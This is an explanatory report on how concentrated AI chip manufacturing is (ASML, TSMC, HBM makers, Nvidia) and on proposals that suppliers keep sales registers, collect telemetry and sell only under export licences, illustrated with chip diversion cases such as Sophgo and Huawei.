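# Concentrated AI chip manufacturing and proposals to require sales registers, telemetry and licences from suppliers

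## What are AI chips, and what would their suppliers be asked to report?

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run artificial intelligence models in data centres. Training is the long computation that produces a model. Inference is running the finished model, which takes far less computation for each answer. AI chips include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend chips. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, the most widely used Nvidia chips in 2023 sold for $10,000 to $40,000 each, and a developer needs thousands of them, wired together, to train a leading model.

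Only a handful of companies can make AI chips, so researchers and legislators have proposed putting duties on these suppliers instead of on the many users of AI. A supplier might have to report each sale, collect data from its chips after delivery, or obtain a licence before selling. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act, a chip-tracking measure, to the annual US defence bill.

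Any reporting duty has to apply to specific companies, and a chip passes through many before anyone runs a model on it.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs and sells Blackwell GPUs, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures the chips. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. It now makes some Blackwell chips at a plant near Phoenix, Arizona.

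The foundry starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and prints circuits onto it in layers. It prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet light, a process called EUV lithography, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Each finished wafer holds many copies of the same circuit, and each copy is called a die once it is cut out.

A die also needs memory close by, because an AI model's numbers have to reach the processor very quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides this with stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in Taiwan and Japan.

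Advanced packaging then joins the dies and the memory into one unit. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS, the parts sit side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin wiring layer with far denser connections than ordinary packaging allows. A Blackwell GPU combines two very large dies with eight stacks of HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* reported in July 2026 that TSMC does all of its CoWoS packaging in Taiwan, so a die made in Arizona travels roughly 7,000 miles across the Pacific to be packaged.

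The packaging plant is also a natural place for a regulator to begin counting AI chips. HBM and advanced packaging go almost entirely into AI products, whereas foundries also print advanced wafers for phones, personal computers and networking equipment, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. Packaging also comes fairly late in the manufacturing process. In its estimates, Epoch AI assumes a manufacturing lag of 12 weeks for processor dies and 8 weeks for memory and packaging.

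Server makers such as Foxconn and Wistron then mount the packaged GPUs on trays and build the trays into racks. Both are setting up plants in Texas to do this for Nvidia. The finished servers may go directly to the company that will operate them, or through a distributor or reseller. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) lists one reseller, International Computer Concepts, an Illinois firm with a hub in Malaysia, among the Nvidia partners that the new export rules affect.

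The chips are finally installed in a data centre. Its operator might be an AI developer, a general cloud company such as Amazon, or a neocloud, which is a cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips. When chips are rented, the customer whose model runs on them never takes delivery of them and may well be in a different country.

Diversion means moving a chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow. In late 2026 Bloomberg reported finding Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre, and the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte then confirmed that it had originally shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia, according to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. If the reports are right, these chips were diverted after all the manufacturing steps were finished.

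### Three duties

**Keeping sales records.** A regulator could require suppliers to contribute to a sales register, a record of each covered chip, its successive owners and its stated location. For example, a server maker that sold 500 GPUs to a Malaysian cloud company would file the serial numbers, the buyer's name and the address of the data centre. According to the essay in Asterisk, manufacturers already mark advanced chips with unique numbers that are fairly hard to remove. A register would list an owner for each number, with an update whenever the chip changed owners, and would also track damaged and retired chips. Governments already do this for cars, but they do not seem to have such a list for GPUs. After the Shanghai story, for instance, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, urged Nvidia to disclose which companies were buying them.

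**Collecting telemetry.** Telemetry is data that a chip or its software sends about its identity, location, condition or use. For example, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls.

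Nvidia first described the software in December 2025 as an opt-in service to help data centre operators keep their machines fully used and working properly, not as an enforcement tool. A small program on each server reads power draw, temperature, utilisation, errors and configuration, and streams the readings to Nvidia's cloud. The software can also perform attestation, which uses a key held in the chip to prove the chip's identity cryptographically. According to Nvidia, the GPU measures its own state and signs the measurements, and an Nvidia server compares them with expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support attestation. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, can run the software without it.

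**Selling only under licence.** An export licence is government permission to send a controlled product to a given buyer or country, often with conditions. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with earlier US export rules, but in 2025 the US government told the company that it would need a licence to ship the chip to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer had a use for, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). More recently, the Trump administration has allowed sales of the stronger H200 to Chinese customers case by case.

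A licence acts before the sale, while records and telemetry are mostly useful afterwards, so the duties depend on each other. A licence for sales to a data centre in Johor achieves little if nobody can tell whether the chips are still there a year later. Even an accurate register of addresses changes nothing unless some addresses are off limits. The duties also suit different companies, since a distributor can keep a sales ledger but would struggle to add attestation to a chip that someone else designed.

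### Why chips, and not data or algorithms

The usual case for regulating AI through its hardware comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere. To make an AI model, developers need skilled people and three technical inputs: data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it has four properties that the others mostly lack.

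Compute is *detectable* because large-scale AI takes up space and electricity. The paper gives the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, which at 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips draws more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling, storage or networking. A facility that size needs permits, a power connection and a building that shows up on satellite images. The paper acknowledges that an operator could hide one underground or inside another industrial site, and that satellite images do not show what the computers are doing.

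A chip is *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds it can keep other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. It can also do only so much work at a time, so one person's use leaves less for others. Data and algorithms are different. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

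Compute is also *quantifiable*. An inspector can count chips, and each chip model has a known speed, memory capacity and rate of communication with neighbouring chips. Talent is harder to measure. Universities have tried for decades to measure scientists' productivity through citation counts, but the results vary by field and favour older researchers.

Finally, its *supply chain is concentrated*. Several steps each depend on one to three companies, and newcomers cannot quickly add to the supply, since EUV lithography alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop. This concentration strengthens the other three properties. For example, a government that knows how many chips left the packaging plant can check everyone's later declarations against that total.

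Sastry and colleagues also rated each input, and the trained model that comes out at the end, on all four properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

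The ranking reflects the authors' judgements, not measurements, but it is hard to dispute. Excludability depends on possessing the chip, which a supplier gives up when it sells. After a chip is diverted, the smuggler's customer is the one who can unplug it. A supplier keeps some control over a chip it has sold only if a licence, a contract or the chip's own software provides it.

The column for trained models shows a second limit, which is that control over chips is most effective before and during training and much less effective once copies of a model are in circulation. A developer may need tens of thousands of chips to train a model, but a single copy might run on a few dozen, and a thief can steal the model as a file. Better algorithms weaken the control further because they let developers reach the same capability with less hardware. The paper also acknowledges that some specialised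 models could be dangerous while needing little compute.

The paper brought together arguments that had already been made separately. The essay in Asterisk, from the year before, had quoted OpenAI researchers who in 2020 described chips as "countable, trackable, and inspectable". The paper's market shares and account of US regulation date from February 2024, before TSMC had made any Blackwell wafers in Arizona, so it is not a guide to today's market. It also does not recommend a register or any other specific scheme. Its authors disagreed about which of their ideas were desirable, and the University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence*, a summary published with the paper, described the proposals as exploratory.

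### Two purposes

Governments could want supplier records for two quite different reasons, and the choice affects which chips the records have to cover.

One purpose of reporting is to enforce export controls, which requires knowing whether a chip is in a permitted country and held by a permitted user. Chips that stay in the supplier's own country hardly matter for this purpose, but diverting even one server is a violation, whatever its new owner does with it.

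The other aim is to oversee who can train very capable AI. A regulator with this aim would care about large concentrations of chips anywhere, including at home, and could ignore a university with a few dozen. The Asterisk essay described how this might work. The register would show who owned enough chips to train a leading model. Those owners would have to register large training runs in advance, stating what they meant to build and how they would test it, and a regulator could then check each run against its declaration. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 took a step in this direction by requiring companies to notify the government of training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and to report where their largest computing clusters were. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

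Current US law on AI chips mainly serves to control exports. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains that the Commerce Department already has broad power to allow or block exports of advanced chips without consulting Congress. The bills before Congress in December 2026 build on that power. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports them, wants a rule under which "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the draft of the act that a House committee passed in March 2026. That draft applies to chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one, so an American developer that bought 100,000 GPUs and installed them in Texas would have nothing to report.

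The two purposes overlap in places. In November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a rule that Eastland describes as a first step towards blocking Chinese firms from using clusters that could train advanced AI models, wherever those clusters are. The rule uses an oversight criterion, what a cluster can train, but applies it to customers from one country. Oversight of training would also need something like export controls, because a register of chip owners loses its value if they can move the chips to a country that does not enforce the rules.

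## Why do so few firms make most leading AI chips?

Placing requirements on suppliers, whether to police exports or oversee AI training, only works if nearly every leading AI chip passes through a few companies. A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain with so few firms that a rule on them covers nearly all output. Some stages fit this definition much better than others, and for different reasons, so some chokepoints will probably last longer than others.

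### Who holds each stage

No single measure covers the whole supply chain. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, publishes foundries' shares of revenue every quarter and also publishes shares of the HBM market. The nearest equivalent for packaging is a capacity forecast that TrendForce (2026), a Taiwanese market tracker, relayed from institutional investors. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* adds up the computing power that each chip designer shipped in the last quarter of 2025, in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured by peak 8-bit operations per second.

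| Stage | Main firms and home countries | Latest share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | ASML 100% | EUV machines sold |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (US) | TSMC about 90% | Output on advanced processes, as Epoch AI estimates it for 2025 |
| All foundry work, old processes included | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC (China), UMC (Taiwan), GlobalFoundries (US) | 75%, 6%, 5%, 4%, 3% | Revenue, July to September 2026 |
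| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | 50%, 33%, 18% | HBM sales, April to June 2026 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE and SPIL (Taiwan), Amkor (US) | TSMC about 67% to 74% | Forecast CoWoS capacity for 2026, worked out from the investors' figures |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon (US), Huawei (China) | 66%, 22%, 5%, 5%, 3% | Computing power shipped by these five, October to December 2025 |
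| Server assembly | Foxconn and Wistron (Taiwan), Dell and Supermicro (US) | Nvidia's own servers about 20% | Part of Nvidia's data centre revenue from H100 servers it packaged itself, on a 2023 estimate |

The design shares are the least certain figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimates built from company accounts and analysts' reports, gives ranges that mostly span a factor of two, and Epoch AI has the least confidence in its numbers for Amazon. That caution seems justified, because a January 2026 version of the database put Amazon's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at about 388,000 H100-equivalents, while Voronoi gives 221,000.

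The foundry shares measure revenue, and TSMC charges more for a wafer than foundries that run older processes. Counterpoint Research also attributes part of the industry's growth in 2026 to higher wafer prices. A 75% share of revenue therefore does not necessarily mean that TSMC makes 75% of the world's contract wafers.

There is no comparable recent figure for server assembly, but the 2023 estimate cited in Epoch AI's methodology suggests that most Nvidia servers came from other companies.

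These shares also do not measure how much of each stage's output goes into AI. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies.

### What keeps rivals out

ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines depends on its suppliers as much as on its own engineers. Each machine makes EUV light by firing a laser at tiny drops of molten tin, tens of thousands of times a second. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Zeiss makes the mirrors and Trumpf makes the laser. Both German companies developed their parts with ASML over many years.

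A rival would have to find or create equivalents of these firms and of many lesser-known ones. It would then have to sell its machines to the few companies that can use them. TrendForce, citing equipment vendors, puts the price at more than $150 million per machine. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon sell older kinds of lithography machine but never brought an EUV machine to market.

**Fabrication.** A foundry pays for most of a fab (a chip factory) before it sells a single wafer from it. Suppose, for illustration, that a fab costs $20 billion, lasts five years and can process 40,000 wafers a month. If it runs full for its whole life, it makes 2.4 million wafers, and its construction and equipment cost about $8,300 per wafer. If it runs half full, they cost about $16,700 per wafer. A newcomer with few customers is therefore at a disadvantage even if its machines and engineers are as good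 as the leader's.

TSMC has no trouble filling its fabs. In the second quarter of 2026, demand from AI servers kept its 3nm and 5/4nm lines fully booked, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). (Labels such as 5nm and 3nm refer to generations of manufacturing process. Smaller numbers are newer, and generally mean that more transistors fit on a die.)

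The second advantage of volume is yield, which is the fraction of dies on a wafer that work. Engineers improve yield by finding out what causes defects, and they find out by running a lot of wafers. A simple textbook formula is

*Y* = e<sup>−*DA*</sup>

where *Y* is the yield, *D* is the average number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the die. Suppose that the leading foundry has 0.1 defects per square centimetre and a rival has 0.2:

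| Die | Leader's yield | Rival's yield |
|---|---|---|
| Phone chip, 1 cm² | 90% | 82% |
| AI chip die, 8 cm² | 45% | 20% |

The rival could make up the difference on the phone chip with a modest discount. But it would need more than twice as many wafers to deliver the same number of working AI dies, each roughly as big as one of the two dies in a Blackwell GPU. Real yields are better because designers include spare circuits and sell chips with a few faulty sections switched off, but a foundry with a higher defect rate still loses far more on large AI dies than on small dies.

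A foundry improves its yields by filling large orders, and good yields help it win more of them, so the leader tends to stay ahead. Samsung's recent history fits this pattern. Counterpoint Research mentioned the poor yield of Samsung's 2nm process in every quarterly note from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, Samsung's share of foundry revenue fell from 10% to 6.4%, while TSMC's rose from 65% to 75%.

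Customers also find it hard to switch foundries. A designer lays out billions of transistors to suit one foundry's process, using circuit blocks already proven there. To make the same chip at a second foundry, the designer would have to redo much of the layout and testing. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cost of designing a leading AI GPU at more than $500 million on a 5nm process and gives projections of more than $700 million at 3nm and below. Adapting the chip for a second foundry would cost less than the original design because the architecture carries over, but the extra cost would presumably still deter most designers.

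The three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are also the three largest makers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. This is because an HBM stack consists of DRAM dies that the maker has thinned, piled up and wired together vertically. A newcomer would have to become good at making DRAM and then at stacking it, and one bad die can ruin a whole stack. Chip designers also test each company's HBM before buying it in quantity.

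These barriers have kept outsiders away, but they haven't stopped SK Hynix, the leader, from losing share to Samsung. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix's share of HBM fell from 64% to 50% and Samsung's rose from 15% to 33%, according to Counterpoint Research. Counterpoint expects Samsung to gain further as Samsung ships HBM4, the next generation.

Advanced packaging is cheaper to enter than fabrication because it needs no EUV machines. TSMC leads largely because it developed the CoWoS packaging process and sells it alongside its wafers, so customers don't have to arrange the two separately. Epoch AI's benchmarks put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, but demand still exceeded supply.

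Nvidia owns no fabs, so the fixed costs and yields of manufacturing do not explain its leading position in AI chips. The cost of design does not explain it either, because even $700 million to design a chip is a small sum for Google or Amazon, or for Nvidia, whose data centre revenue was $115.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2025.

Software explains more of the concentration. Since 2007 programmers have been able to write general-purpose code for Nvidia's GPUs with its CUDA platform, and a great deal of AI code now relies on it. A customer who switches to another chip has to adapt that code, tune it again for speed and find people who know the new tools. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which counts citations of chips in open AI research, projects that Nvidia's chips will receive 44,715 of 49,339 citations in 2026, or about 91%. Nvidia's share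 of computing power is much lower, at 66%. The most likely reason for the gap is that Google keeps many of its TPUs for its own work, so researchers elsewhere learn on Nvidia's chips and keep using them.

Nvidia also sells the network between the chips. A leading model is too big for one GPU, so developers split it across many, and the speed at which the GPUs exchange data matters about as much as the speed of each one. Nvidia's most popular Blackwell product is a rack of 72 GPUs joined by the company's own NVLink connections. A competitor has to match the whole rack and its wiring, which is harder than matching a chip. From February to October 2025, networking brought in about $20 billion of Nvidia's $131 billion in data centre revenue, according to accounts Epoch AI collected.

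These reasons apply only weakly to server assembly. According to one cost breakdown cited by Epoch AI, a complete server with eight H100s, including networking parts, sells for about 38% more than the eight GPUs alone. The assembler adds metal, power supplies, cooling, ordinary processors and labour, which many companies can do.

### Measuring the concentration

Economists often sum up a market's concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. To calculate it, take each firm's share as a percentage, square it, and add up the results. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. For three firms with shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, the index is

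70² + 20² + 10² = 4,900 + 400 + 100 = 5,400.

Because the index squares each firm's market share, the biggest firm accounts for nearly all of the total. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission treat a market as highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. They presume that a merger in such a market harms competition if it would raise the index by more than 100 points.

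HBM in the second quarter of 2026 scores

50² + 33² + 18² = 2,500 + 1,089 + 324 = 3,913,

which is more than twice the threshold. A year earlier the figure was 4,762, so the market has become less concentrated although no new firm has joined it.

For foundries in the third quarter of 2026, the five largest firms give

75² + 6² + 5² + 4² + 3² = 5,625 + 36 + 25 + 16 + 9 = 5,711,

which is more than three times the threshold. The small foundries that make up the other 7% hardly change the result. Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026) lists shares for ten foundries at the end of 2025, and the firms ranked sixth to tenth add only about 9 points between them.

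Measured concentration depends heavily on which chips are counted as part of the market. Total foundry revenue includes chips for cars and washing machines, which older processes can make well. If only advanced processes are counted, TSMC's share of about 90% by itself contributes about 8,100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures market concentration by summing the squares of firms' percentage shares.

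Measured concentration in chip design depends even more on how the market is defined. Voronoi's figures for computing power give an index of about 4,800. But Google and Amazon built nearly all of their chips for their own data centres, and a company buying chips for its own building at the end of 2025 could not really have bought a Google TPU. Excluding Google and Amazon raises Nvidia's share to 89% and the index to about 8,000. A merger authority would lean towards the higher figure, because its concern is buyers' choices. An estimate of all the world's AI computing power would need the lower one, since a TPU can train a model whether or not it was sold.

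The index is also an imperfect guide to chokepoints. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is much less concentrated than foundry work by this measure, yet three firms supply practically all of it, so a regulator with records from those three would miss very little. For this purpose, a regulator needs to consider how many firms there are and whether more are likely to appear, regardless of how evenly they divide the market.

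### Who might break in

**Samsung, Intel and Rapidus.** TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) noted that Intel and Samsung, TSMC's rivals in fabrication, both brought 2nm devices to market in the first quarter of 2026. TechInsights did not expect TSMC's first 2nm device until the third quarter. Intel's was Panther Lake, a laptop processor, and Samsung's was the Exynos 2600, a phone processor.

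Both companies designed these chips themselves, and both chips use small dies. As the yield figures above suggest, making them does not mean that either company could make a die several times larger for an outside customer at a competitive price. TSMC's 2nm process began earning revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and its continued growth in the third quarter helped raise TSMC's share, while Samsung's slipped from 6.9% to 6.4%. Samsung is winning some AI work, including orders for the logic dies at the bottom of HBM stacks, but its foundry revenue is growing more slowly than the market.

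Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with heavy government support, has much further to go. It has been working towards mass production at 2nm in 2027, using technology from IBM. Public money can cover much of the fixed costs by paying for the fab, but it can't supply the experience of running millions of wafers. A designer with a $700 million chip would take a large risk by giving its main order to a foundry that has never produced one in volume.

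Design is the stage that large newcomers have managed to enter. A cloud company can spread the cost of a chip over its own data centres and does not have to persuade anyone else to buy it. It can also hire another firm to do part of the work. Google designs the overall architecture of its AI chip, the TPU, while Broadcom, an American chip company, does the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Epoch AI found that by the end of 2025 Google held more AI computing power than any other company, mostly because of its TPUs. Google now also sells TPUs to other companies, and its customers in 2026 include the AI developer Anthropic.

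So is Nvidia losing its hold? Not on the evidence to the end of 2025. Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for the five big designers gives:

| Designer | Share of computing power, Q1 2024 | Share of computing power, Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 62% | 61% |
| Google | 13% | 20% |
| Amazon | 14% | 10% |
| AMD | 6% | 5% |
| Huawei | 5% | 3% |

The total shipped in a quarter roughly quadrupled over this period, from 0.9 million to 3.9 million H100-equivalents. Google took considerable market share from the smaller designers, though the early figures for those designers, especially Amazon, are rough. Nvidia kept its share. Sales of Google's TPUs to outside customers could change this, in 2026 at the earliest.

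Even if Google gained a large share of the market, fabrication would remain concentrated at TSMC, which makes the leading chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. TSMC's records would therefore still show a regulator nearly all of the dies, whereas Nvidia's would cover less of the market as Google grew. However, TSMC may not know who ends up with the chips.

The shortage of CoWoS, TSMC's packaging technology, has done more to let in competitors than any government programme. Chen and Chen report in *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27* that Nvidia had already reserved most of the coming supply, so other designers had to look elsewhere. I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* describes overflow orders going to the packaging specialists SPIL and Amkor, and growing interest in EMIB, Intel's alternative to CoWoS.

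Until recently, outside packagers often did only the last part of a CoWoS job, mounting a finished assembly of dies on its base. They are now moving into the harder step of attaching chips to the interposer wafer. TrendForce (2026) relayed a Taiwanese press report that ASE and SPIL are building their own lines for this step, with backing from customers such as AMD. TSMC would still make the wafers but would send them straight to ASE or SPIL, bypassing its own packaging plants.

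Counting AI chips where they are packaged becomes harder as TSMC's partners take on more of the packaging. In 2023 a regulator could have counted most of the chips from TSMC's records alone. In the investors' forecast, TSMC reaches 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and its partners add another 50,000 to 60,000, so a regulator who left the partners out could miss a quarter to a third of the chips. The same forecast shows the shortage narrowing from about 20% of demand in June 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year. That will weaken customers' motive to try new packagers, but the owners of the new lines will still want to fill them.

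The concentration therefore looks most durable at the start of the supply chain. A new competitor to ASML would need years to develop a machine and its suppliers. TSMC's challengers already have fabs, so they could catch up sooner, but the gap is widening in the figures for 2026. HBM will probably stay with the same three firms for some time, in changing proportions, while packaging and design spread from one dominant company to perhaps half a dozen serious ones. A regulator could supervise that many firms without great difficulty. The bigger threat to full coverage is the separate supply chain that Huawei and Chinese toolmakers are building, because its firms would not answer to the same regulator.

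### More places, not always more firms

Whether a new factory reduces concentration among chipmakers depends on who owns it. In March 2025 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion, for six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. If these plants eventually made a third of TSMC's leading-edge wafers, Taiwan's share of world leading-edge output would fall from about 90% to about 60%. TSMC's share would still be 90%, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for this stage would not change.

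| Development | Does it add a firm? | Does it add a place? |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC fabs in Arizona | No | Yes |
| New packaging lines at ASE and SPIL | Yes | Not much, as both have their main plants in Taiwan |
| Intel packaging AI chips in the United States | Yes | Yes |
| Google's TPUs, made by TSMC | Yes, in design | No |
| Rapidus in Hokkaido, if it succeeds | Yes | Yes |

Concentration in one place and concentration in a few firms create different problems. An earthquake or a blockade could stop production in Taiwan however many firms operate there, and the remedy is to make chips in a second location too. Location also matters legally, because American officials can inspect a plant in Phoenix on their own authority but need Taiwan's cooperation to inspect one in Hsinchu. The number of firms determines how many companies have to keep records and how much each can charge. If TSMC has fabs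 on two continents, a duty to report on chips still applies to only one company.

The investment in Arizona has so far made less difference than its size suggests, even to where chips are produced, because dies made there still went to Taiwan for packaging in mid-2026.

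## What does each supplier know about where chips go?

A die made in Arizona and packaged in Taiwan passes through several companies before it reaches a data centre. Each company keeps records for its own purposes, such as invoicing, honouring warranties and tracing faulty parts. A supplier could easily give a regulator copies of those records. Finding out something it has no business reason to know, such as who will own a chip two sales later, would be much harder and might be impossible.

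| Supplier | What it ordinarily knows | What it usually doesn't know | Firms a rule would have to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Which fab has each EUV machine | Which chips the machine prints, and for whom | 1 |
| Foundry | Its customer, the process, the size of the die and the number of wafers | How fast the finished chip is, and who buys it | 3 at the leading edge, about 5 if older processes down to 16/14nm count |
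| HBM maker | How many stacks it sold, of what type, and to whom | Which processor each stack ends up beside | 3 |
| Packager | What is inside each finished unit, and how many units it made | Who will use them | About 6 |
| Chip designer | Each chip's performance, serial number and first buyer | Whether the buyer resells or rents out the chip | 4 large ones, and dozens of smaller ones |
| Server maker | Which chips are in which server, and the delivery address | Where the server goes after delivery | Probably dozens |
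| Distributor | The buyer's name, payment and delivery address | Whether the buyer is a front for someone else | Probably hundreds |
| Cloud operator | Where the chips are, and which accounts use them | Who ultimately controls a customer | Hundreds or more |

The counts leave out Chinese firms. The figures for server makers, distributors and cloud operators are only guesses at the right order of magnitude.

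### Suppliers that make the chip

ASML delivers each EUV machine to a particular fab and helps maintain it there, so it could estimate how many wafers the fab can print. But the same machine can print phone processors one week and GPUs the next.

A toolmaker's service visits may be more useful to a regulator than its sales ledger, because the visits show whether a machine is still where it should be. The House Select Committee on China found that gaps in servicing and verification after the sale allow Chinese fabs to maintain restricted tools.

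A foundry knows much more about each chip. It has the circuit layout, which it needs to print the die, and it knows how many wafers the customer ordered and where the foundry sent them. It may not know what the customer will build. A customer can have two or more dies joined in one package, and if another company does the packaging, the foundry has to rely on the customer to tell it what the finished package contains.

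HBM makers' sales figures can be used to check the numbers other suppliers report. A Blackwell GPU needs eight stacks of HBM, so if the three makers sold 8 million suitable stacks, there would be enough for at most 1 million Blackwell GPUs. A designer that reported many more would need to explain the discrepancy.

Memory makers can still lose track of where their stacks go. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to see how they were made, found older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Both memory makers said they had stopped selling to Huawei after US controls in 2020, according to *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle. Huawei might have stockpiled the memory before then or bought it through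 someone else, and the makers' sales ledgers would not show which.

The packager is the first company to handle the complete chip. It can count the dies and memory stacks in each unit, and the units that leave the plant. The delivery address it has for them is often just the next factory, where a server maker will mount the chips.

### Suppliers that know the customer

A chip designer such as Nvidia knows its direct customers well. It often also knows the large companies that buy its chips through server makers, because it helps those companies plan and run their data centres. It is less likely to know who buys from a small reseller.

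The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips, shows how American officials use a designer's records. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, after its own monitoring found signs of possible diversion. According to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, the department asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the next month. American agents also went to Singapore that June to check on site, with help from local officers. The sales records could show what Megaspeed had bought, but the agents had to visit to see what it still had. The government did not announce any charges against Megaspeed in its account of the investigation, published in November 2026.

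Server makers can match a GPU's serial number to a server and a delivery address. This is how Gigabyte could confirm that it had shipped the servers later found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia. A distributor is closer to the buyer, but it may know only a company name, a bank account and a warehouse.

The cloud operator knows the most about how chips are used, including which building they are in, which customer rents them, for how long and how that customer pays. Its records are much more informative than an address alone because, as CSIS points out, a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

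A customer's name may not reveal who owns it. Under a US rule of November 2026, exporters are therefore expected to obtain and keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including checks on whether Chinese companies own or control them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping.

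### Few firms, or firms that know the user

The companies that are easiest to supervise know the least about who ends up using the chips. A rule on ASML, TSMC and the three HBM makers would cover five companies based in four countries, but none of them could reliably name the user of a given chip. Cloud operators usually could, but they are harder to supervise because there are many of them, some are new, and they work under dozens of legal systems.

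Combining records from several suppliers would help, but errors add up along the way. Suppose that a chip changes hands four times, from foundry to packager, server maker, distributor and cloud operator, and that each handover has a 95% chance of being recorded correctly. The chance of an unbroken history is then

0.95<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.81,

so nearly a fifth of the chips would have a gap somewhere. This is optimistic, since a smuggler would not leave the gap to chance but would look for the seller with the worst records.

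A regulator could still use packagers' totals to work out how many chips were missing, but not where they went. The totals would not help if the foundry was wrong about who its customer was.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

TSMC once made Huawei's AI processor, the Ascend 910, but US restrictions in 2020 cut Huawei off from TSMC's fabs. Sophgo, a Chinese AI chip designer with links to the bitcoin-mining machine maker Bitmain, later ordered a similar chip. Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* notes that Sophgo was not on the US list that restricted Huawei. Checking Sophgo's name against that list therefore would not have flagged the order.

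The arrangement came to light in autumn 2024, when an outside firm, TechInsights, took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside, according to BusinessWorld's *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*. The die matched the one Sophgo had ordered. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, which denied ever doing business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

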